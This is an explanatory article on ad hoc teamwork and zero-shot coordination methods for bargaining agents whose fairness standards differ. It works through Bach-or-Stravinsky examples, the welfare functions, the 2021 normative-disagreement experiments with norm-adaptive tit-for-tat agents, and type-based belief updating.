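# Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination methods in bargaining with an unknown fairness standard

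## Cooperating with strangers, and why bargaining is a different problem

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination are two research problems in artificial intelligence about how an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions, can work well with a partner it has never met. For example, rescue robots from several countries may arrive at the same earthquake, self-driving cars from competing manufacturers may share a junction, or a new trading program may have to deal with an old one that nobody can change any more.

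Most of this research assumes that everyone involved wants the same outcome, an assumption that fails in negotiation. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale but want different prices, and each may sincerely believe that a different price is fair. A negotiating agent has to work out how its partner behaves, as any teammate must, and also which deals its partner would consider fair.

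### Two ways to prepare for a stranger

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar partners it does not control, usually by adapting during play. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge to their field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. In their opening example, a cyclist falls badly in a foreign park and several bystanders run over to help. They do not all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, but they have to divide up the work. The bystanders are a team because their goals are, in the paper's words, "perfectly aligned".

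The paper also proposes a test. It draws a team that can do some task acceptably from a pool of agents, replaces a random member with the candidate, and records the team's score. It then does the same with a rival candidate and repeats the comparison over many tasks. The candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The partners are left as they are, including any odd habits. If a partner has a fixed strategy, the candidate should learn that strategy and play the best response to it, which is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most with that partner. If the partner also adapts, the analysis is complicated even in very small games.

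In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) identify three assumptions behind work in the field: the agent has had no chance to coordinate in advance, it cannot change its partners, and everyone shares an objective. They loosen the last assumption slightly by allowing individual rewards to differ as long as they do not conflict with the common task. For example, one footballer's contract may reward goals and another's may reward assists. Bargaining is at or beyond the limit of this assumption, because both sides want a deal but are in conflict over which one.

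Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method that lets agents trained separately with the same method work well together when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as the question of which learning rule several firms should all agree to use when each builds its own agent. The agents will meet in situations that nobody can list yet, and the firms cannot tell each other what strategies their agents learn.

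"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination uses a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that practises with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, but nothing in the game favours any one of them. Two agents that practised separately therefore match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If training instead steers both agents toward a choice that a stranger could also find, they both pull the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time.

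Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the levers to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. Suppose an agent must join a population whose members all practised with copies of themselves, each with its own favourite among the nine levers. In ad hoc teamwork, this population is fixed, and the agent's best response is to pull one of the nine at random, because no such partner ever pulls the 0.9 lever. Zero-shot coordination optimises everybody's training at once, so the best choice is the 0.9 lever. Over several rounds, an ad hoc agent could watch its partner and copy it, whereas the pure form of zero-shot coordination that Hu and colleagues describe leaves an agent no time to update.

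The distinction between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork has since blurred. Zero-shot coordination originally required unseen partners to come from the same algorithm, but later work also admits humans and partners from other algorithms, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). Mirsky and colleagues go further and classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork with identical rewards. The distinction is still useful for bargaining because, when the partner holds a different view of fairness, a designer who controls one agent has very different options from one who can recommend a method to everybody.

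### Self-play and cross-play

Both fields rely on the same pair of measurements. Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained with, and cross-play tests it with a partner that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current formulas. Write J(a, b) for the average score when agent a takes the first seat and agent b the second. Let one training run produce the pair (a₁, a₂) and another run the pair (b₁, b₂). Then

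self-play score of the first pair = J(a₁, a₂)

cross-play score of the two pairs = ½ [ J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂) ]

A large gap between the two averages means the agents rely on conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both sides follow it.

Agents can score far worse in cross-play than in self-play. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score at most 25, Hu and colleagues trained agents that averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Five years later, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues nearly closed this gap in the two-player game. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports scores of 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play with a standard learning algorithm. The main change was a larger training bonus for keeping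 choices random, which stops agents from settling into arbitrary habits. With a small bonus, the same algorithm scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play in the four-player game. A larger bonus does not always work, even among teammates. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Researchers seldom have several independent teams, so they usually run one program from different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as strangers. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut in the game Yokai. They trained agents with other-play, a method that exploits a game's symmetries, using eleven versions of the code that differed in technical details. The average cross-play score was 4.89 when agents came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, so the shortcut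 held up in this one game. But all eleven versions trained agents on the same reward, whereas two firms that build negotiators may differ in what they count as a good outcome. Changing the random starting point or network size does not reproduce that difference.

### What the shared payoff was doing

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no reason to exploit each other. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this division and notes that an agent meeting strangers in a mixed-motive game needs to cooperate with like-minded partners while staying robust against partners who try to exploit it.

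Because the payoff is shared, an agent also loses nothing by giving way. It can switch from its preferred lever to its partner's, since both levers give a payoff of 1. It can therefore adapt as quickly and completely as it likes, and whatever is best for it is also best for its partner. When payoffs differ, however, the best response to a stubborn partner is often to accept the deal that partner prefers.

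Cooperation is also easier to score. Stone and colleagues' test adds up a team score, and J in the cross-play formula is a single number. When two players have separate payoffs, each game produces two numbers. To say whether 4 for one player and 1 for the other is better than 2 each, an evaluator has to choose a rule for comparing the results, and that rule is already a view about fairness.

Bargaining also changes the question that Hu and colleagues put to designers. Firms whose agents share a payoff can agree on the learning rule with the highest cross-play score, because that rule is best for all of them. But a firm whose agents mostly sell would prefer a rule that leads to high prices, so agreeing on the training method becomes a negotiation too. Treutlein and colleagues note in passing that players in general can prefer different equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player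 gains by deviating alone). They analyze only fully cooperative games, where this difficulty cannot arise.

### The bargaining problem and a small example

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a situation in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines this mathematically as a set of payoff pairs that the players could reach by agreement, together with the status quo, the pair they get without any agreement. The status quo is the no-deal outcome, and its payoffs are the disagreement values, d₁ and d₂.

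For agents that act in a game instead of signing a contract, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Here we consider bargaining problems in which both players prefer every one of these equilibria to no deal.

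Their smallest example is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, and each chooses B (Bach) or S (Stravinsky) without seeing the other's choice. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 prefers that both choose B, player 2 prefers that both choose S, and a mismatch is the no-deal outcome, with d₁ = d₂ = 0. Neither player can gain by causing a mismatch, so neither is tempted to break an agreement, and the only difficulty is agreeing on B or S.

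Suppose both players can see a coin that lands on B with probability p, and both follow it. Their expected payoffs are

V₁ = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

V₂ = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

The coin allows deals between the two pure ones. In repeated play, the players can take turns instead, and strict alternation between B and S gives the same average result as a fair coin. The players in this game are bargaining over a single number, p, which player 1 wants to be 1 and player 2 wants to be 0.

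Without a coin or any other common signal, the players can still randomise separately. In the only equilibrium where both do so, player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3, which leaves player 2 indifferent (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2), and player 2 chooses B with probability 1/3, which leaves player 1 indifferent (1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2). Their choices differ five times in nine, and the expected payoffs are 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Each would do better if both chose the option the other prefers, since player 1 gets 2 when both choose S and player 2 gets 1 when both choose B.

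### Four fairness standards

A fairness standard is a rule for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. A welfare function expresses such a standard as a formula that scores outcomes. Stastny and colleagues list four well-known welfare functions. In the table, M₁ and M₂ are the most that players 1 and 2 could each get under any deal. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards choose only among efficient deals.

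| Standard | Which deal it selects | p | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest V₁ + V₂ | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | largest min{V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂} | 0 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | smallest difference between (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) and (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |

The utilitarian sum is 4 + p, so under that standard the coin should always land on B. Player 2 gets 2 − p and is the worse-off player whenever p is above 0, so under the egalitarian standard p should be 0.

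The Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². Its slope, 2 − 4p, is zero at p = 1/2, where the product reaches its maximum of 4.5. Raising the probability of B slightly from there would increase player 1's payoff by the same percentage as it reduced player 2's. The two pure deals both have a product of 4, so without a coin they tie under the Nash standard.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms also gives a unique solution, in which each player gets the same fraction of its maximum possible payoff. Player 1's maximum is 4 and player 2's is 2, so player 1 should get twice as much as player 2. Solving 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) gives p = 1/2, and each player gets three quarters of its maximum.

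The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals coincide here only because of the particular payoffs. Suppose the players can't use a coin with p above 3/4. Neither standard selected such a coin, and the Nash deal doesn't change. But player 1's best possible payoff drops from 4 to 3.5, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal to p = 0.4, with payoffs (2.8, 1.6).

All four standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names does not change the result. In other games, impartiality can be enough to determine a fair outcome. If the two concerts paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average, and every impartial standard would accept it. Impartiality can also rule out unreasonable demands. Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial welfare function prefers a deal worth (1, 11) to one worth (15, 10), even though (1, 11) is efficient and better for player 2.

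In the asymmetric game, each of the two pure deals has an impartial principle behind it, and so does the even coin. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for situations in which agents act on different welfare functions that recommend different outcomes. If a utilitarian player 1 chooses B and an egalitarian player 2 chooses S, both get nothing. This failure doesn't depend on selfishness, because it also occurs when each player's principle favours the other player. An egalitarian player 1 then chooses S, a utilitarian player 2 chooses B, and both still get nothing.

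### What an agent may not know about its partner

Ad hoc teamwork methods usually predict what a partner will do. In bargaining, three separate facts can explain a partner's behavior: its payoffs, its fairness standard and its willingness to yield.

Stastny and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's payoffs, meaning what each deal is worth to them. They admit that this may be unrealistic, since negotiators often have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. Without that knowledge, an observer who sees player 2 choose S cannot tell an egalitarian with small payoffs from a utilitarian with large ones. Suppose player 2's payoffs are really ten times larger, so that the concerts pay (4, 10) under B and (2, 20) under S. A utilitarian then switches from B to S, because the payoffs sum to 22 under S and 14 under B. An egalitarian switches from S to B, because player 1 now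 gets less than player 2 at either concert and does better under B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are still a fair coin toss, because rescaling one player's payoffs does not affect them.

The fairness standard is the rule the partner uses to judge deals once the payoffs are known. Willingness to yield is how readily it accepts a deal that its own standard does not recommend. Two egalitarian partners may both open with S, but one switches to B after a single mismatch and the other never switches. Although they agree completely about what is fair, a utilitarian player 1 will get 4 per round with the first partner after that mismatch, and at most 2 per round with the second. Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive policies, which yield by design because they can follow more than one norm depending on what they have observed.

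People can accept less than they consider fair. In the bargaining experiment of *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), subjects playing entrepreneurs signed deals between 5.8 and 13.1 points below what they called fair. In all four conditions, the deals were closer to the investors' idea of fairness. A partner model that had learned the entrepreneurs' beliefs perfectly would therefore have overestimated what they held out for. Willingness to yield can also depend on the other party. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people proposed fair trades without any explicit incentive to do so, and suggests that they may become more aggressive if they realise they are negotiating with language models that concede easily. This suggestion is conjecture, but it describes a partner whose behaviour changes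 in response to the agent's own flexibility.

These distinctions mostly do not matter in common-payoff research. The agent and its partner share the same payoffs, so they do not have to agree on a fair division, and the agent only has to learn the partner's convention and skill. Does an agent built by these methods still reach an efficient deal with a partner whose fairness standard it does not know, and if so, whose standard does the deal follow?

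## Agents trained on different fairness standards: the 2021 experiment

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents to cooperate, then matched agents from different training runs. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, the new pairs usually still cooperated. They did worse in bargaining games, where some pairs whose members had learned different fairness standards earned almost nothing. Agents that could switch between standards recovered most of the loss.

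The experiment models two companies that each train a negotiating system offline and then deploy it without agreeing on how the systems should divide the gains.

### Which games leave room for disagreement

In the paper's taxonomy, a coordination problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria in which the players lose out if they disagree about which one they are playing. In a pure coordination problem, such as the lever game, the players' interests are identical. They may still fail to coordinate, but they have no conflict of interest for a fairness standard to resolve.

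A bargaining problem is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. The players can then settle it with a shared fair coin. In an asymmetric problem, some pairs have no such counterpart, so impartial standards can conflict, as they do in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

Social dilemmas are difficult for a different reason, which is that each player can gain by breaking a cooperative arrangement. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves its partner with −3. Each player always does better by defecting, but there is no reasonable dispute about what cooperation means. Mutual cooperation maximizes both the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards also select it.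 A game can be both a social dilemma and an asymmetric bargaining problem, and an agent then has to work out whether a partner that looks uncooperative is cheating or following a different fairness standard.

### What counts as a norm

A welfare function ranks outcomes, but an agent also needs to know what to do when its partner departs from the outcome it expected. Stastny and colleagues therefore define a norm for two players as a package with three components for each player i:

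- a set of normative policies, which comply with the norm
- a rule pᵢ that takes the history of play so far and returns True if a deviation calls for punishment and False otherwise
- a set of punishment policies.

A policy is compatible with the norm if it follows a normative policy whenever pᵢ is False and a punishment policy whenever pᵢ is True. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is that both players always choose B, even after the other deviates. Continuing to choose B punishes the deviation, because a player who switches to S gets 0 instead of 1 or 4. Always choosing S is a norm for the same reason. More generally, any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm whose punishments make deviation unprofitable.

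A norm-adaptive policy has a set of at least two norms and a function that selects one of them after each possible history. The policy then acts as a policy compatible with the selected norm would. Every norm in the set must be selected after at least one history. The definition doesn't specify how to choose a norm well. Agents can also disagree about how to resolve disagreements, and the paper allows for this with higher-order norms, whose normative policies are themselves norm-adaptive.

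### The games and the learning algorithms

The experiment uses four games, two of which are asymmetric bargaining problems.

| Game | Asymmetric bargaining problem | Social dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players cooperate when each collects only coins of its own colour.

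Stastny and colleagues designed the asymmetric version so that what counts as fair would be in dispute. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest combined reward but benefits one player more than the other. Under a standard that also includes equality, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

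The first learning algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit fairness standard. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff against the partner's current policy. A LOLA learner also considers how its adjustment will affect the partner's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two policies, player 1's update is

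θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η set the sizes of the two players' learning steps. The first added term is the ordinary adjustment, and the second steers the partner's learning toward policies that are better for player 1. In social dilemmas, this can produce agents that reward cooperation and punish defection.

The second algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, adapts the rule "cooperate, but answer defection with defection" to games where cooperation takes a long sequence of moves. The original version trains one policy pair to maximise the sum of payoffs and another policy to punish. Stastny and colleagues let the designer replace the sum with any welfare function w. During play, the agent compares the reward from its partner's actual move with the reward from the move the cooperative policy would have made. It adds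 up the differences as a debit, and when it detects defection, it punishes for a calculated number of steps. In this experiment, the punishment policy minimises the partner's reward.

They trained these agents with two welfare functions. One was the utilitarian sum. The other, an inequity-averse function, subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

w(IA) = V₁ + V₂ − β × (expected gap between the players' smoothed rewards)

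The smoothing gives recent rewards more weight than old ones, and β sets how heavily inequality is penalized. Without the smoothing, a round of Bach is worth 5 − 3β under this function and a round of Stravinsky is worth 4, so the inequity-averse agent prefers Stravinsky when β exceeds 1/3.

### Scoring agents without choosing a standard

Scoring every pair by total payoff would have favoured the utilitarian agents. Stastny and colleagues instead scored each pair by whichever of the tested welfare functions made it look best:

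score = the largest value, over the tested functions w, of (w achieved − w at no deal) / (best possible w − w at no deal)

In the concert game, always choosing Bach scores 1 on the utilitarian function, always choosing Stravinsky scores 1 on the inequity-averse function, and constant mismatching scores 0. The score measures how close a pair came to some recognised cooperative deal, but not which player's standard prevailed. Two pairs with the same score can have divided the gains very differently.

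### Cooperation in one game and failure in the other

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair of separately trained LOLA agents cooperated. Each training run had led to the same outcome, so an agent from another run behaved much as the original partner had.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft from March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the raw payoffs for 40 training runs of the concert game, which reached different outcomes. Most pairs learned always to choose Bach, always to choose Stravinsky, or to alternate. Their policies could remember only the previous round, which made these three patterns easy to learn. The patterns are also the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash deals, so each of these pairs had in effect settled on a fairness standard without anyone specifying one.

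Average payoffs were (2.69, 1.34) in self-play and (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play. Since every round pays (4, 1), (2, 2) or (0, 0), these averages imply that agents trained together matched in about 90% of rounds, and agents trained separately in about 45%. Separately trained agents therefore did about as well as two players who randomise independently in equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat agents make it possible to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of training separately, because the designer chooses the standard. The draft reports these average payoffs for the concert game:

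| Standards of the two agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Training the agents separately barely reduced cooperation when they had the same fairness standard, but cooperation failed completely when their standards differed, regardless of which player held which. If the two companies had agreed on either welfare function beforehand, their agents would have had little trouble cooperating.

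Having only one cooperative outcome makes it easier for agents that have not trained together to cooperate, but does not guarantee that they will. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports cross-play results in a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for methods that, like LOLA, train agents to influence how their partners learn. Agents trained with two of these methods, Shaper and M-FOS, scored above 16 when paired with agents trained with the same method, but only about 5 to 7 when paired with each other.

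### Disagreement mistaken for defection

Tit-for-tat agents failed differently in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, a utilitarian agent doesn't classify an inequity-averse partner as a defector. The partner gains nothing by choosing S while the agent chooses B, so it builds up no debit. The agent keeps choosing B, the partner keeps choosing S, and neither has a procedure for responding to the mismatch.

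In the asymmetric Coin Game, the same kind of disagreement can lead to retaliation. An inequity-averse player who benefits less from Cooperation coins will sometimes take a Disagreement coin, which is its fair share under its own standard. A utilitarian partner expects it to help collect the next Cooperation coin instead. Because the Disagreement coin gives the player an extra reward, as cheating would, the partner starts to punish it. Stastny and colleagues observed agents treating moves as defection even when those moves served an impartial welfare function.

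The paper also proves that mutual punishment can become permanent. Suppose each agent follows the best policy for its own standard until its partner deviates, and from then on always takes the action that minimizes the partner's best possible payoff. In the concert game, a utilitarian player 1 opens with B and an egalitarian player 2 opens with S. Each sees the other's move as a deviation and punishes it by repeating its own, so both get 0 forever. Self-play would not reveal this problem, because partners that trained together never trigger the punishment.

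### An agent that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues changed tit-for-tat so that it takes a set of welfare functions instead of one. The adaptive agent works as follows:

1. It starts with one welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the matching cooperative policy.
2. It watches for moves that do not fit this policy and checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function that it also accepts.
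3. If so, it draws again from its set and plays according to the new draw, which may be the same function as before.
4. If no accepted welfare function explains the partner's behaviour and the agent detects defection, it punishes as the original algorithm would.

The order of the checks matters because an agent that looked for defection first would punish a partner that took a Disagreement coin for reasons of fairness, before considering any other explanation.

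Suppose an adaptive player 1 in the concert game accepts both standards and starts with Bach, while player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse standard. They mismatch, and player 1 recognises the other standard and chooses again, with an equal chance of picking either one. If one round were always enough to recognise the standard, the pair would mismatch twice on average before settling on Stravinsky. If both players were adaptive and started at random, they would mismatch once on average and then settle on either concert with equal probability.

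In the paper's concert-game experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. An adaptive agent does no worse than a rigid one when its partner insists on a single standard, since rejecting that standard often means no deal. However, a rigid agent can get its preferred deal every time with an adaptive partner, a problem that "Adapting to a partner without being exploited" examines.

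The March draft contains a simpler version for agents that can communicate. Both agents announce which welfare functions they accept, and the protocol picks one at random from those both accept, or uses default policies if they accept none in common. This avoids the mismatched rounds, but the agents may want different probabilities for the random choice. Stastny and colleagues point out that the agents would then have to bargain over those probabilities too.

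### Why the roles matter

The asymmetric Coin Game is a harder test because agents can mistake fair play for cheating. The table gives the average normalized score for each pairing of tit-for-tat agents, with the first player's accepted standards in the rows and the second player's in the columns.

| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian | Second player: inequity-averse | Second player: both |
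|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player score 0.12. An inequity-averse first player and a utilitarian second player score 0.92, more than two utilitarians do. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but the rules of the game suggest a likely reason.

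Suppose the first player benefits more from Cooperation coins. If the second player is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins as compensation, and a utilitarian first player punishes it. If instead the first player is inequity-averse, it is willing to let the second player take some Disagreement coins, but a utilitarian second player doesn't want them, so neither has anything to punish.

On this reading, different standards do the most damage when one player claims more than the other thinks it deserves. If each player would concede at least as much as the other claims, they can cooperate without agreeing on what is fair. But this does not help in games like the concert game, where the players also end up mismatched if each defers to the other.

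The usual cross-play score would hide this difference because it averages both seatings, giving (0.12 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.52. Agents that nearly always fail in one seating and nearly always succeed in the other would appear to cooperate moderately well. A company that sells negotiating software to both landlords and tenants would want to see the two scores separately.

Adaptability also helped more in the first player than in the second. Making the utilitarian first player adaptive raised the failing pair's score from 0.12 to 0.91, whereas making the inequity-averse second player adaptive raised it only to 0.69. This is possibly because an adaptive first player recognises a claim to fairness and doesn't punish it. An adaptive second player can drop its claim, but a rigid first player may already have started punishing by then. Adaptability is probably most valuable in the agent that would otherwise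 retaliate. It may lower the score slightly where there was no conflict to begin with, since the inequity-averse first player's score with a utilitarian fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the first player became adaptive. The table gives no margins of error, so a gap this small could be noise.

### How far the results reach

No direct replication of the Coin Game table seems to exist. Some choices in the experiment also made the standards look more distinct than they were. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues discarded the tit-for-tat agents that trained on the utilitarian function but learned the egalitarian outcome. This was reasonable in a test of what happens when standards differ, but a company could train an agent that learns the wrong outcome and not notice. Two firms that had agreed on a welfare function might therefore still deploy agents that disagree.

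The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game are weaker evidence than the tit-for-tat results. Nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and for comparison Stastny and colleagues labelled as "utilitarian" those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Pairs with different labels therefore did not fail much more often than pairs with the same label. Stastny and colleagues also excluded runs in which neither agent learned to collect any coins.

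More recent work confirms that separate training runs can settle on incompatible outcomes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on repeated Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each prefers that the other swerve. In the baseline condition, each of five runs settled on one of the two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If two agents from different runs had both learned to go straight, they would crash when paired.

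The tit-for-tat agents also needed to know their partner's rewards, both in training and during play, because an agent cannot otherwise calculate how much its partner gained from an unexpected move. Knowing the rewards may still not be enough if the agent compares them badly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied inequity aversion among agents whose rewards differed for the same work. In one game, ten agents harvested apples that regrow only if some remain, and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. Half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. The penalty for falling behind was so heavy for the low earners that they stopped moving. Under a related method that rewards agents for keeping payoffs equal, the low earners targeted the high earners with the beam, since removing them narrowed the gap.

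Demir and colleagues addressed this by measuring each agent's reward relative to its own lowest and highest rewards so far, which resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. They also gave agents with more influence on the game a stronger incentive to behave fairly, and let them rely on local information about others. With these changes, the agents cooperated more and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. The study shows that a poor measure of fairness can create conflict among agents that share it. It doesn't test normative disagreement, because all agents in a given run used the same fairness method.

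The adaptive agent's other main limitation is its list of norms, which contained only two welfare functions. Designers wrote both the list and the rule for switching by hand. According to the draft, they chose the two functions largely for convenience, since standard learning methods can optimise them. In the Coin Game, a partner that followed some third standard could look like a defector. Agents can also disagree for reasons unrelated to welfare functions, such as different beliefs about what will happen after a deal.

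Agents with no shared norm may need outside help. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar deadlock among language-model agents with conflicting constraints. A moderator who only summarised the discussion could not break it. The paper calls this failure non-convergence without an arbitrator.

A longer list of standards would cover more partners, but random redrawing would take longer to find a match. If an agent draws evenly from n standards and its partner insists on one of them, the agent will fail n − 1 times on average before the first match. That is one failure with two standards and nine with ten, and nine failures may use up a short negotiation. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the standards the partner is more likely to hold, but their algorithm doesn't estimate those probabilities from the partner's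 moves.

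## Type-based reasoning: inferring a partner's fairness standard from its moves

An agent using type-based reasoning starts with a list of types, which are hypotheses about how its partner behaves or what it values, and shifts its belief toward the types that best predicted the partner's moves. Mirsky and colleagues describe type-based methods as common in ad hoc teamwork. These methods can identify a fairness standard within a few moves if the partner openly acts on it. They can fail when a partner gains by imitating a standard it does not hold, and partners in bargaining have a reason to do that.

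### Updating beliefs and choosing a move

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a general version called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). In HBA, a type is a complete program for playing the game, which takes the history of play and returns a probability for each move the partner might make next. A type can be a fixed habit or a learning algorithm.

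The agent begins with a prior, P(type), which is its belief before it has seen any moves. It then updates this belief as follows:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × π(move 1 | type) × π(move 2 | type) × …

Here π(move | type) is the probability that a partner of that type would make the observed move. The agent rescales the results so they sum to 1.

In the planning step, the agent picks the action a with the highest expected value:

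value(a) = Σ P(type | history) × π(b | type) × [u(a, b) + γ × best value from the next round on]

The sum runs over all types and all partner moves b, u is the agent's own payoff, and γ sets how much future rounds count. The agent also updates its beliefs along each imagined future, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent would learn from it. Computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so in practice the agent looks only a few rounds ahead.

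Suppose the agent is player 1 in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. It considers two types for player 2: a utilitarian who chooses B and an egalitarian who chooses S, each with a 10% chance of error. At first, it treats both types as equally likely.

| Player 2's moves so far | P(egalitarian) | P(next move is S) | Expected payoff from B | Expected payoff from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
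| S | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.64 |
| S, S | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

After two S moves, the egalitarian type has probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. The agent opens with B but switches to S after its partner's first S move. Without errors, it mismatches with an egalitarian once, while the adaptive agent of Stastny and colleagues, which redraws its standard at random, would mismatch twice on average.

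Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, extend an older theorem to show when such learning works. If the partner's type never changes and the agent gives that type a positive prior probability, the agent's predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as one likes. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn its partner's type, which can matter a great deal in bargaining.

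### Priors can decide who gets the better deal

*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested whether the choice of prior matters even though beliefs change quickly. It compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. In 57 of these games, the players disagreed about which outcome was best. The agent always considered ten possible types for its partner, including the true one.

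The agent often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20. The prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the partner's adaptation to those moves changed how play continued. An agent that looked far enough ahead could correct a bad start, but looking only somewhat further ahead sometimes increased the prior's effect.

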